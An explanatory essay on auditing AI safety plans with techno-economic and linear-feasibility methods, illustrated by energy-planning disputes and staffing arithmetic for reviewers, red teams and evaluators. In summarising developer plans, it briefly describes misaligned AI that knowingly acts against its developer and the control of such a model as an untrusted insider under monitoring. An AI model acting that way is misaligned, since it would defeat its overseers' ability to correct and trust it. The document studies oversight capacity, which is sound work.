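# Bottom-up techno-economic modeling as an audit of AI safety roadmaps

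## What a techno-economic model is and what a safety plan contains

Techno-economic analysis estimates the inputs, output and cost of a technical system from a model of how the system works. It grew out of the design of chemical plants, and engineers now use it across the energy, fuel and materials industries. An AI safety roadmap, or safety plan, is a published statement of what a developer, government or research group intends to do, or recommends doing, to keep AI systems safe. Such a plan usually includes staff to review what AI systems do, tests before release, teams that attack the systems to find weaknesses, and computing power for safety research. These all use limited resources, so an analyst can audit a safety plan much as an engineer would check a factory design, by working out how much of each resource the plan requires and comparing that with what the organisation has.

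### A worked example: electricity from gas

To model a power station that burns natural gas and sells electricity, an analyst starts with the physical process, before considering money. A turbine turns part of the heat from the burning gas into electricity, and the rest escapes. If half the heat becomes electricity, each megawatt-hour sold takes two megawatt-hours of gas.

A techno-economic model also includes prices. Macro's *Techno-Economic Analysis Simplified*, a guide for users of an energy-planning model, gives figures for one gas-fuelled plant in 2018 dollars. Fixed running costs, which the owner pays whether or not the plant runs, are $63.91 a year per kilowatt of capacity. Variable running costs other than fuel are $5.63 per megawatt-hour. Gas costs $15.08 per megawatt-hour of heat, so at 50 percent efficiency the fuel for a megawatt-hour of electricity costs $30.16.

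The model also has to include the cost of building the plant. This illustration assumes that construction costs $2,000 per kilowatt, that repaying this with interest takes a tenth of the sum each year, and that the plant runs for 85 percent of the hours in a year. One megawatt of capacity then produces 7,446 megawatt-hours a year, and the costs add up as follows.

| Item | Calculation for one megawatt of capacity | Cost per megawatt-hour |
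|---|---|---|
| Construction | $200,000 a year ÷ 7,446 | $26.86 |
| Fixed running costs | $63,910 a year ÷ 7,446 | $8.58 |
| Variable running costs | given directly | $5.63 |
| Fuel | $15.08 ÷ 0.5 | $30.16 |
| Total | | $71.23 |

In general form:

cost per unit = (yearly capital charge + yearly fixed costs) ÷ yearly output + variable cost per unit + fuel price ÷ efficiency

The total matters less than how it changes when an input changes. Engineers therefore change one input at a time to see which ones alter the result, a method called sensitivity analysis. If the plant runs for half as many hours, the construction and fixed costs are spread over half the output, and the price of a megawatt-hour rises to about $107. If the gas price doubles instead, a megawatt-hour costs about $101.

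The US Department of Energy's National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL, 2022) also builds a performance model before estimating any costs. It gives each estimate an error range that depends on how much of the design the engineers have settled. At the concept-screening stage, with at most 2 percent of the project defined, the true cost may be 20 percent below the estimate or 100 percent above it. With 10 to 40 percent defined, the range narrows to 10 percent below and 30 percent above. The ranges are lopsided because early estimates tend to be too low, presumably because people forget items more often than they invent them. Applied to the construction cost assumed above, the concept-screening range runs from $1,600 to $4,000 per kilowatt, which puts the electricity at about $66 to $98. Most AI safety plans are at a comparably early stage, so an audit of one should use ranges at least as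 wide.

Analysts use techno-economic models to decide what to research as well as to estimate costs. NETL compares new designs with reference cases for current technology, and uses the comparison to find where further research would cut costs most. *Techno-Economic Analysis for Hard-Tech Innovation* (Burk, 2022) applies the method to technologies still in development, from carbon capture to batteries, where research is slow and expensive and an error in early calculations can waste years.

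### Bottom-up and top-down

The gas-plant calculation is a bottom-up model because the analyst adds up separate activities, each with its own quantity and unit cost. A top-down model starts from totals. An economist might take a country's yearly spending on electricity, relate it to past incomes and prices, and project next year's spending without describing any turbines. This approach is good for capturing responses that spread through an economy, such as households using less power when its price rises, but not for finding out whether the country has enough turbines.

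The same contrast applies to AI oversight. Suppose a developer announces that it will spend 5 percent of its budget on human review. A top-down analyst can compare that share with last year's or a competitor's. A bottom-up analyst asks what the reviewers will do. Suppose the company's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, run a million sessions a day. If software sends one session in a thousand to a person, and each takes fifteen minutes to examine, the reviews take 250 hours a day. At six hours of careful reading per person, the company needs 42 reviewers on duty every day, including weekends. These numbers are invented, but the company could measure the real ones, and a critic who doubts the total can point to the specific number that looks wrong.

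### What safety plans look like

Some plans are closer to research programmes than to schedules. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to handle AI that matches or exceeds the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It concentrates on the dangers of misuse, where a user directs the system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

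To prevent misuse, the developer first runs evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. If the results show a dangerous ability, the developer adds protections. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, limits access to vetted users, and guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. It also monitors use for signs of harm, mostly with automated classifiers and sometimes with people. Then a red team, a group that attacks the system to find failures, tries to get past the protections. Real attackers may put in far more effort, so Shah and colleagues give the red team advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the defences.

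The proposed defence against misalignment has two parts. The developer tries to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions.

Several of the paper's background assumptions are about resources. Because AI may become more capable than its overseers, the approach uses AI to help human overseers, which moves part of the work from staff to computers. The researchers find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that a developer can add quickly to its present training methods. If AI speeds up AI research, they expect very little calendar time to notice and fix problems.

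A developer's safety framework is usually more specific about procedure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July 8, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, publishes periodic Risk Reports on its models, and has internal and external checks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version of the policy, in 2023, went further in one respect, committing Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it expects to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It describes the roadmap goals as public goals rather than hard commitments, so an auditor should not score a missed goal as a breach.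 GovAI traces parts of California, New York and European Union law to developers' safety frameworks.

People with no models to release also write safety plans. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends safeguards for a hypothetical US government project, including protocols for pausing development, a board with binding authority, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the staff who manage the risks.

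### What the promises use up

Nearly everything in these plans draws on labour, compute, money or calendar time, and often on more than one.

Developers state calendar time more precisely than any other resource. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. When it engages outside reviewers, it asks for their public comments within 30 days. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures. These intervals can be hard to meet. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The company said the delay had made the tests better, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

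Some deadlines depend on how fast the models grow. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that OpenAI's framework called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in algorithms. If it grew sixteenfold in a year, OpenAI would have to run four rounds of testing, Anthropic two and Google DeepMind one. The same rule can therefore commit a company to very different amounts of work, depending on a growth rate the rule doesn't state.

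Compute means processing by computer chips. Language models use much of it on tokens, the words and fragments of words that they read and write, and a monitor that reads another model's output uses additional tokens. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measurement of how the company allocates compute, so outsiders have at least a first count to work from.

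Safety plans describe labour as roles more often than as headcounts. In its 2024 plans for stronger safeguards, Anthropic described a cascade in which a small, cheap model scans content, a more capable one examines whatever looks suspicious, and people take the cases that need human judgement. It did not estimate how many cases would reach them. Anthropic's experts also draft the Risk Reports, and the outside reviewers must have long experience of testing AI and no financial interest in the company. Anthropic concedes that no well-established organisations exist for this kind of review, so budgeting for it would not by itself make reviewers available.

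Money is the least visible of the four resources, partly because developers spend it on the other three. Extra chips or analysts take months to arrive after a company pays for them, and no amount of money can recover a week lost before a release.

The resources needed to keep a promise can also change. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding holes in its filters against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. It met the goal in October with an automated system that matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons on the biological filters. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty had taken weeks to months. An auditor who had estimated the people and months needed for this goal would have had to redo the estimate to cover compute and the engineers who built the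 system.

These plans mostly lack quantities. Nearly all the goals that Anthropic (2026) lists in its roadmap have target dates, such as January 1, 2027 for comprehensive monitoring of its internal AI development, but none has a published figure for staff, compute or money. The policy makes one senior employee responsible for ensuring that its implementation gets "sufficient resources" but doesn't specify the amount. The company redacts parts of the public roadmap, so fuller figures may exist internally. But the goals do compete for resources, even though each looked achievable when the company set it. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for a study of extreme security measures from May 15 to September 30 because it had decided to put the relevant resources into a broader security upgrade.

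### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Anthropic's policy covers something like each of three questions about a safety plan: whether the organisation can carry it out, whether it is worth what it costs, and whether it would make AI safe. On the first, the roadmap goals are meant to be achievable. On the second, each Risk Report has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which is similar to asking whether a safeguard repays its cost. On the third, each report has to assess the risk that remains after all the protections.

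A feasible safety measure may not be worth repeating, and its results may not show how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describe a check that the company ran on a sample of its training data, looking for conflicts with the principles it wants its models to follow. The check worked as planned but found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. The automated red team was also feasible and met Anthropic's test for success, but its results concern the strength of certain filters and leave open how likely a catastrophe is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming methods in general can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

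A techno-economic audit checks whether the organisation can carry out the plan. The plan is feasible if some set of values for its variables would keep it within all its limits at once. A feasible plan can still be poor value or leave AI dangerous.

Anthropic has already started what amounts to a techno-economic analysis of one of its own measures. In May it postponed a study that was to list the components extreme security would need, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. At that point the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mostly to find out how much productivity its staff would lose by working in them, and it planned to run some AI systems in isolation in the near future. An audit of the whole roadmap would also have to include the security upgrade to which the company diverted the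 study's resources in May.

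## How such models have fared in energy planning

Energy planners have used techno-economic models for decades, with mixed results. Critics found that one famous plan for the US grid did not match its own tables, and its lead author later admitted he had not explained the discrepancy. Cost forecasts have been worse, with errors in both directions. Solar power became far cheaper than most models projected, while new kinds of chemical plant usually cost more than their builders expected.

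### Hydropower in a fully renewable grid

Jacobson, Delucchi and colleagues (2015), in *Low-cost solution to the grid reliability problem*, set out to show that wind, water and sunlight could supply all the energy used in the 48 contiguous US states by mid-century, including for transport, heating and industry. Because wind and sunshine vary, their model, LOADMATCH, compared supply with demand every 30 seconds over six simulated years. When wind and solar power ran short, it first postponed flexible demand by up to eight hours, then drew on stored energy, and used hydropower only as a last resort. In the simulation, supply met demand at every step, at about 11.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, without gas, nuclear power or large batteries on the grid. Scientific American's *Landmark 100 Percent Renewable Energy Study Flawed, Say 21 Leading Experts* linked the study to several state energy plans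 and a Senate bill.

Clack, Qvist and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of a proposal for reliable low-cost grid power*, compared the plan's results with its inputs. The supporting tables implied a maximum hydropower output of 145 gigawatts, already about 50 percent more than the country had, but one of the graphs showed hydropower delivering about 1,300 gigawatts.

A reader can find the same problem with a little arithmetic. In the plan, hydropower produces 2,413 terawatt-hours over 52,548 hours, an average of 46 gigawatts (a terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatts for one hour). According to the plan, this average is 52.5 percent of the turbines' maximum output, so that maximum is about 87 gigawatts. The graph shows hydropower peaking at fifteen times that amount.

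Jacobson replied that he and his colleagues had intended the peak. Dams would get extra turbines, so that the same yearly amount of water could pass through in shorter, stronger bursts. He wrote in EcoWatch's *4 Reasons Nuclear and Fossil Fuel Supporters Criticizing 100% Renewable Energy Plan Are Wrong* that Clack had known this since a February 2016 email, and that the turbines were an assumption, not a modelling mistake. The reply is internally consistent, because gigawatts measure a rate, terawatt-hours measure a total, and a reservoir can release the same total faster. At 1,300 gigawatts, the plan's yearly hydropower would last about 13 days, which might be enough if it were used only as a last resort.

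But the extra turbines would need pipes, tunnels and space, as Clack and colleagues pointed out. The published cost included none of this. In *Note to National Review*, Jacobson (2017) conceded that the original paper had not made the assumption clear and had left out the cost of the turbines, which he put at about 3 percent of the total cost of energy. He wrote that the legitimate question was how high a discharge rate US dams could reach by 2050.

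The yearly total also remained in dispute. Clack and colleagues reported that US hydropower had averaged 281 terawatt-hours a year over 25 years, with a maximum of 356.5 in 1997. The plan assumed a constant 402 terawatt-hours a year, 13 percent above that maximum. Jacobson rejected this criticism too.

Another of the critics' checks was weaker. They objected that the graphs showed up to 1,944 gigawatts of flexible demand, which users can postpone, when a table in the paper listed only 1,064. Jacobson replied that the table gave yearly averages, which a peak can exceed. The paper's totals support him, since demand of 82,695 terawatt-hours over 52,548 hours averages 1,574 gigawatts, almost exactly the total in that table. Comparing a peak with an average is an easy mistake, and it can make a sound plan look impossible.

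*Simulation Demonstrating a 100% Stable Grid With 100% Wind, Water, and Solar* (Jacobson, 2017) also showed how to do without the new turbines. The simulation covered the United States and Canada combined, with 158 gigawatts of hydropower, close to what the two countries had. More solar thermal plants and batteries able to deliver 1,000 gigawatts for about two hours made up the difference. Energy cost 10.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 10.3 cents in a run with the extra turbines. This resolved the conflict, at least within the model and at its prices, but it relied on batteries, which the 2015 plan had left out because they cost more than other storage.

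The two sides could not settle their disagreement about prices by looking up data, because nobody in 2017 knew what interest rate builders would face in the 2040s. The plan assumed that investors would want a return of 3 to 4.5 percent a year. Clack and colleagues thought they would want 6 to 9 percent, which could double the cost of electricity to 22 cents. Over thirty years, the yearly repayment on each $1,000 of construction is $51 at 3 percent, $73 at 6 percent and $97 at 9 percent, so a doubling requires a rate at the top of their range.

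The exchange settled fairly little. Both sides accept that the modelled peak was far above existing capacity, and Jacobson accepts that the paper neither explained nor priced the turbines needed to reach it. The exchange left open whether the dams could take those turbines and whether a fully renewable grid would be cheap. Jacobson sued Clack and the journal's publisher for defamation, seeking more than $10 million from each, and withdrew the suit two days after a hearing at which the judge was openly sceptical. The appeals court upheld an award of legal fees to the defendants but declined to judge the science, and Deahl (2024) wrote in *Jacobson v. Clack* that "[f]or all we know Jacobson has the better of the scientific debate."

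Later research has also been mixed. *Effects of Deep Reductions in Energy Storage Costs* cites an analysis of nearly 1,000 cases in which low-carbon plants that can run on demand made electricity cheaper than wind and solar alone. *Robust capital cost optimization of generation and multitimescale storage requirements*, a study of the Australian grid, reports that newer work has addressed many of the old criticisms and that most studies find near-zero emissions feasible.

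### Solar power and the limits that did not hold

The most influential energy forecasts come from integrated assessment models, which model the economy, the energy system and the climate together and inform the United Nations' climate panel. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and were all below 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by 15 percent a year.

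The gap between these rates compounds over time. A solar installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate. Even at the most optimistic projected rate, it would have cost at least $54. At the actual rate, it cost $20. Way and colleagues report that such models also overestimated the cost of batteries, which had fallen by roughly 10 percent a year for decades, and underestimated how many batteries people would install. Modellers call these results projections to signal that they are not forecasts, but governments used them to plan climate policy.

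The teams knew that technologies get cheaper with experience. Many of their models included a learning curve, also called Wright's law, which relates the cost of a unit to the total number produced so far:

cost now = starting cost × (total produced so far ÷ total produced at the start)^−b

The exponent b determines how fast the cost falls as production grows. If b is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20 percent, and ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. The trouble came from limits that the modellers added. Some set a floor below which the cost could not fall, and some capped the rate at which countries could build. They added these limits because a model with perfect foresight takes future cost declines into account and, without limits, installs solar power at an absurd pace. But solar costs repeatedly fell below the floors, and Way and colleagues know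 of no evidence for having floors at all.

Their own method keeps the learning curve, drops the floors and adds an error range based on how erratic a technology's past costs have been. They cite tests of about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, made as if from various past dates. The errors were about as large as the method predicted for up to twenty years ahead. When they applied it to solar power, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95 percent range. It did less well for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, because the cost record was short and volatile.

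These tests make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers gave it the amount of each technology that people later installed, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess. The forecast ranges are also wide. Assuming a fast move away from fossil fuels, Way and colleagues projected that solar electricity would cost between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Finally, a learning curve helps only with technologies that improve, and most do not. Fossil fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago after inflation, carbon capture has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive.

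Even among technologies that improve, the rate varies widely. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, found improvement rates from 5 to 40 percent, with 20 to 30 percent typical. If those are cuts per doubling, five doublings leave 77 percent of the original cost at the slowest rate and 8 percent at the fastest. An analyst who picks the wrong rate can therefore be off by a factor of ten even if every other input is correct. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, still describes energy forecasts as systematically underestimating the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

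### The first plant of its kind

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with pioneer plants, the first to use a new industrial process. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the US government wanted to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, but the estimated cost kept rising faster than inflation. The Department of Energy asked the research organisation RAND to find out why.

Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, obtained confidential records on 44 plants from 34 firms in the oil, chemical and minerals industries. Most were pioneer plants, and a few were standard. The researchers compared each plant's actual cost with the estimates its owner had made at successive stages, from early research to finished engineering. The estimates for advanced plants were usually far too low. In the first phase of the project, RAND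 had examined ten energy plants and found that the cost estimates for all ten had risen sharply, even after adjustment for inflation. Only four of the ten were built, and three of those ran poorly.

Three factors explained most of the variation in the errors in cost estimates: how far the technology departed from earlier plants, how well the owner had defined the site and the rest of the project when making the estimate, and how complex the plant was. All three can be known before most of the money is spent. Managers tended to blame events outside their control, such as inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, but the data did not support this. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) had listed changes to a project's scope among the main causes, but the statistical study found that they were not. *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual*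 (Horvath, 1983) explained how to use the study's equations to predict a new plant's cost growth.

The plants also produced less than their designers had promised. More than half missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up, when the early faults should already have been fixed. Plants that used new technology or handled solid materials, instead of only liquids and gases, tended to perform worse. Hess found that basic problems in innovative plants typically take four or five years to fix. A financial plan that assumes full output from the first year therefore gets both the cost and the output wrong.

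The sample probably understates the problem because it includes only finished plants. Projects that owners abandoned after the estimate doubled would not appear in it. RAND's findings also help explain why NETL's error ranges are so lopsided at the concept stage.

The results for solar panels and pioneer plants don't necessarily conflict. Manufacturers make panels by the million and apply what they learn from each batch to the next, while a pioneer plant comes before any of that learning. A technology's first unit can therefore cost much more than planned, even if its ten-thousandth costs much less than planned.

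### What carries over to safety plans

In energy planning, checks on physical quantities have held up better than price forecasts, though the evidence is modest because only one dispute over physical quantities is well documented. The cost projections failed within a decade. Clack and colleagues found the hydropower gap by comparing two numbers from the same plan, without having to predict anything, and years of argument have changed the explanation for the gap without removing it.

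A figure in gigawatts can still be a forecast, however. The caps on how fast countries could build solar power were physical limits of a sort, and they were too tight. That is a reason to be cautious about another objection from Clack and colleagues, that the plan required the United States to add generating capacity at 14 times its historical average rate. Designers also mispredicted the output of the plants RAND studied, which is a physical quantity too. The checks that have held up are closer to bookkeeping: output cannot exceed capacity, and a store that empties at a known rate runs out at a known time.

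In a safety plan, the equivalents are reviewer hours, chips and days before a release, which an auditor can count without knowing salaries. The same confusion over flexible demand can arise here. The 42 reviewers in the earlier example are enough for an average day, but a day with three times as many flagged sessions requires 125 unless some cases can wait.

The range on a cost estimate should depend on what the plan is buying. If a cost has a long record of decline, it can be projected with a learning curve, which may eventually be possible for automated oversight. RAND's data justify suspicion of estimates for anything new, including the outside reviews in Anthropic's plan. The first of those reviews are likely to cost more and take longer than anyone has budgeted.

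## Turning a safety plan into constraints and testing them together

The 42-reviewer calculation checked one promise against one resource. A safety plan contains many promises that draw on the same people, chips and weeks. To audit the whole plan, an analyst has to test whether the developer could keep all the promises at once.

### Writing the promises as quantities

The auditor first chooses one version of the plan and notes its date, because developers revise these documents and don't always announce every change. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of such changes, reports that Anthropic removed a commitment about deleting model weights. The company had announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but had not mentioned this one.

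Each promise then needs a number and a unit. The *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, contrasts a forecast that transactions will "grow greatly" with one that they will average 500,000 a month and grow by 5 percent a year. An estimator can test the second but can do little with the first.

Safety documents contain both kinds of statement, sometimes side by side. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, agree to give their evaluation teams enough time, compute, staff and engineering support. Only the time comes with a figure. An auditor would record the promise like this:

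| What the evaluators need | Unit | Figure in the text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | business days per evaluation | at least 20 for most risks and methods | stated |
| Compute | chip-hours per evaluation | "adequate" | auditor must guess |
| Staff | specialist-weeks per evaluation | "adequate" | auditor must guess |
| Engineering support | engineer-weeks per evaluation | "adequate" | auditor must guess |

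In most audits, the auditor will have to guess more values than the plan states. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. The scores measure what companies commit to on paper, which may differ from what they do. Most of the companies qualified significant actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". An auditor can't tell from such wording whether a promised measure will use any resources, so one solution is to test the plan both with and without it.

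A reader who disputes the result needs the status column to see which numbers came from the developer. GAO advises estimators to record the source and weaknesses of every assumption and to keep all the assumptions in one place.

### From quantities to inequalities

Once the auditor has the quantities, they work out how much of each resource each activity uses. An evaluation, for example, adds to the totals for specialists, compute and calendar time.

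The auditor also writes down how much of each resource is available for this work, and when. A specialist who joins in December cannot test a model released in June, so a plan that covers a year may need a separate staff limit for each month.

The calendar time a plan takes depends on which tasks run in parallel. The European Commission's code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way for a company to search for outside evaluators. If the company opens the call only when the model is ready, the search and an evaluation of 20 business days together take eight weeks.

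For each resource, the amounts that all the activities use must not exceed the supply:

(activity 1 × its requirement per unit) + (activity 2 × its requirement per unit) + … ≤ supply

In symbols, for resource *i* and activities 1 to *n*:

a<sub>i1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>i2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>in</sub>x<sub>n</sub> ≤ b<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>j</sub> is the level of activity *j*, such as the number of sessions reviewed per day, a<sub>ij</sub> is the amount of resource *i* that one unit of the activity uses, and b<sub>i</sub> is the supply of that resource. Each promise adds a minimum, x<sub>j</sub> ≥ d<sub>j</sub>, where d<sub>j</sub> is the level the developer has promised. Reviewing 1,000 flagged sessions at 0.25 hours each takes 250 hours, which is within the 252 hours the 42 reviewers supply.

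The auditor tests whether any set of activity levels satisfies every inequality. These inequalities are linear, meaning that doubling an activity doubles its use of each resource, and standard software can test thousands of them together. Some relationships in a safety plan aren't linear. For example, the number of flagged sessions is the number of sessions multiplied by the flag rate, the share that software sends to a person. If both are unknown, their product is nonlinear. Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, warns that a nonlinear problem may have a solution even when software fails to find one. An auditor can avoid this problem by fixing the flag rate at several values in turn and running a linear test for each.

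If the numbers are right, an auditor learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. Adding an overlooked limit can only make a plan harder to carry out, so a plan that already fails will still fail, while one that passed may now fail too.

### Three teams and 100 specialists

Suppose a developer needs 50 specialists to evaluate a new model, 40 to attack it as a red team, and 30 to review alerts from its monitoring system, all in the same weeks. The developer employs 100 specialists who can do any of these jobs. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic.

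Each team fits within the company's staff of 100, and so does every pair of teams. Evaluation and red-teaming need 90 people, evaluation and alert review need 80, and red-teaming and alert review need 70. But all three together need 120. This is a hidden mutual constraint, a limit that no single assumption breaks but several break together. Any one team's manager, or any two comparing notes, could truthfully report that the company had enough people.

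The example assumes that any specialist can do any job, which favors the plan. If only 45 of the 100 could run evaluations, the evaluation promise could not be met even if it were the only one.

### Proving that a plan cannot work

Let E, R and A stand for the numbers of specialists assigned to evaluation, red-teaming and alert review. The plan requires:

E ≥ 50

R ≥ 40

A ≥ 30

E + R + A ≤ 100

Adding the first three lines gives E + R + A ≥ 120, which contradicts the last line, so no assignment of staff can satisfy all four.

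A theorem by the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas, known as Farkas' lemma, guarantees that every infeasible set of linear inequalities has a proof of this kind. One can always multiply the inequalities by numbers that are zero or positive and add them up to get an impossible statement, here 0 ≤ −20. Formally, if A is the table of coefficients and b the list of limits, exactly one of these is true:

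- some x satisfies Ax ≤ b; or
- some y ≥ 0 satisfies A<sup>T</sup>y = 0 and b<sup>T</sup>y < 0.

The multipliers in y form a certificate of infeasibility. In the staffing example, they are all 1. They become more useful when a shortage of one resource shifts work to another.

Suppose the developer tries to close the gap of 20 specialists by automating alert review. The company has 30 percent of its safety compute free, and replacing one specialist uses 2 percent of the total. If z is the number of specialists replaced, the staff limit requires z ≥ 20 and the compute limit requires 2z ≤ 30. Multiplying the staff inequality by 2 converts the missing specialists into the compute needed to replace them and gives 2z ≥ 40, which contradicts the compute limit. The developer has enough free compute to replace only 15 specialists, which leaves it five short.

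Anyone can check a certificate by hand without trusting the software that found it. But the certificate shows only that the numbers conflict, and a critic can still reject the numbers.

### Finding which assumptions conflict

A real plan may have a hundred inequalities, most of them irrelevant to the conflict. The auditor therefore looks for a minimal conflicting set, a group of assumptions that cannot all hold together but become consistent if any one is dropped. Optimization specialists call this an irreducible infeasible subset. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) credits the concept to a 1991 paper by John Chinneck and Erik Dravnieks.

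The simplest way to find such a set is the deletion filter, which Chinneck explains in his tutorial. The software removes one inequality and tests the rest. If the rest still conflict, the software discards the removed inequality because the conflict doesn't depend on it; otherwise, the software puts it back. It repeats this for every inequality, and whatever remains is a minimal conflicting set.

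Suppose that the three-team plan also has a limit on evaluation compute, which the developer can easily meet. The filter removes that limit, and because the staffing still doesn't work, leaves it out. Without the evaluation promise, the other two teams need 70 people, which is within the limit of 100 specialists, so the filter restores the promise. Removing red-teaming leaves a need for 80, and removing alert review leaves 90, so the filter restores both of those too. Without the supply limit, nothing restricts the teams, so the filter also restores that limit. The minimal conflicting set is therefore the three staffing needs plus the supply limit, and the developer could resolve the conflict by hiring more specialists as well as by cutting a team.

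The filter returns one conflicting set even when the plan contains several. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), the manual for a current solver, notes that such tools generally don't guarantee the smallest set. The usual procedure is to repair the conflict found and test again until none remains.

When conflicts overlap, it matters which constraint is changed. In one of Chinneck's examples, constraints A, B and D conflict, and so do A, C and D. Dropping A or D resolves both conflicts, while dropping B leaves the second. To make a plan feasible, someone has to change at least one member of every minimal conflicting set. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) points out that the number of these sets can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. That is a serious difficulty for industrial models with many thousands of constraints, but probably not for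 a safety plan with a few dozen.

A minimal conflicting set also doesn't show how large the shortage is. A plan that needs 101 specialists and one that needs 1,000 can have the same conflicting assumptions. To measure the shortage, the auditor allows every limit to be relaxed and uses the software to find the smallest total relaxation that makes the plan feasible. In the example, that total is 20 people. This method treats a missing evaluator and a missing alert reviewer as equally bad unless the auditor weights them differently. The software can't choose those weights because they depend on a judgement about safety.

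### When the numbers are uncertain

Staffing needs are uncertain, so suppose each could be up to 30 percent higher or lower than estimated, with every value in that range equally likely. Evaluation, estimated at 50 specialists, would then need between 35 and 65, red-teaming between 28 and 52, and alert review between 21 and 39. The minimums add up to 84, so the plan fits within the 100 available specialists as long as the three needs together exceed their minimums by no more than 16.

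If the errors are independent, the chance that the plan fits is a ratio of two volumes. The three ranges are 30, 24 and 18 people wide, so the possible combinations fill a box with a volume of 30 × 24 × 18 = 12,960. Because 16 is smaller than every side of the box, the combinations that fit form a pyramid in one corner, with a volume of 16³ ÷ 6, or about 683. The plan therefore fits in about 5 percent of cases (683 ÷ 12,960).

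If all three needs are above or below their estimates by the same percentage, the total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 84 and 156. It is at most 100 in about 22 percent of cases (16 ÷ 72).

The needs might well rise and fall together, since a model with unfamiliar abilities could take longer to evaluate, attack and monitor. GAO tells estimators that "[c]orrelation should never be ignored", because leaving it out makes the range of outcomes look too narrow. It cites a Department of Defense and NASA handbook that recommends a correlation of 0.3 when there are no data, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With that value and a roughly bell-shaped distribution for the total, the plan fits about 10 percent of the time.

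Correlation helps this plan only because the plan is short of staff on average. It needs an unusually good outcome to fit, and correlation makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. With 140 specialists, the plan would fit about 95 percent of the time if the errors were independent but only 78 percent if they moved together. To be 80 percent sure of having enough people, the developer would need about 131 specialists in the independent case and 142 in the correlated case.

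These percentages depend on the assumed ranges, and GAO warns that varying inputs by a subjective plus or minus percentage "is not useful". The 30 percent here is only an illustration. A real audit would need ranges based on past projects or on interviews with the people who do the work. Even experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, identifying at best 70 percent of the possible range, according to GAO. It describes a correction that treats their lowest and highest values as the 15th and 85th percentiles. In the example, this widens the range from plus or minus 30 percent to about plus or minus 43 percent. The chance that the plan fits then rises to 14 percent if errors are independent and 31 percent if they move together. An auditor should therefore present such figures as consequences of the assumptions and not treat 5 percent as the developer's actual chance of success.

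### Reporting what would have to change

The usual next step is a sensitivity analysis like the one for the gas plant. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers on valuing flexible investments and found that 66 percent varied one input at a time. Only four used methods that vary all the inputs together and measure each one's influence.

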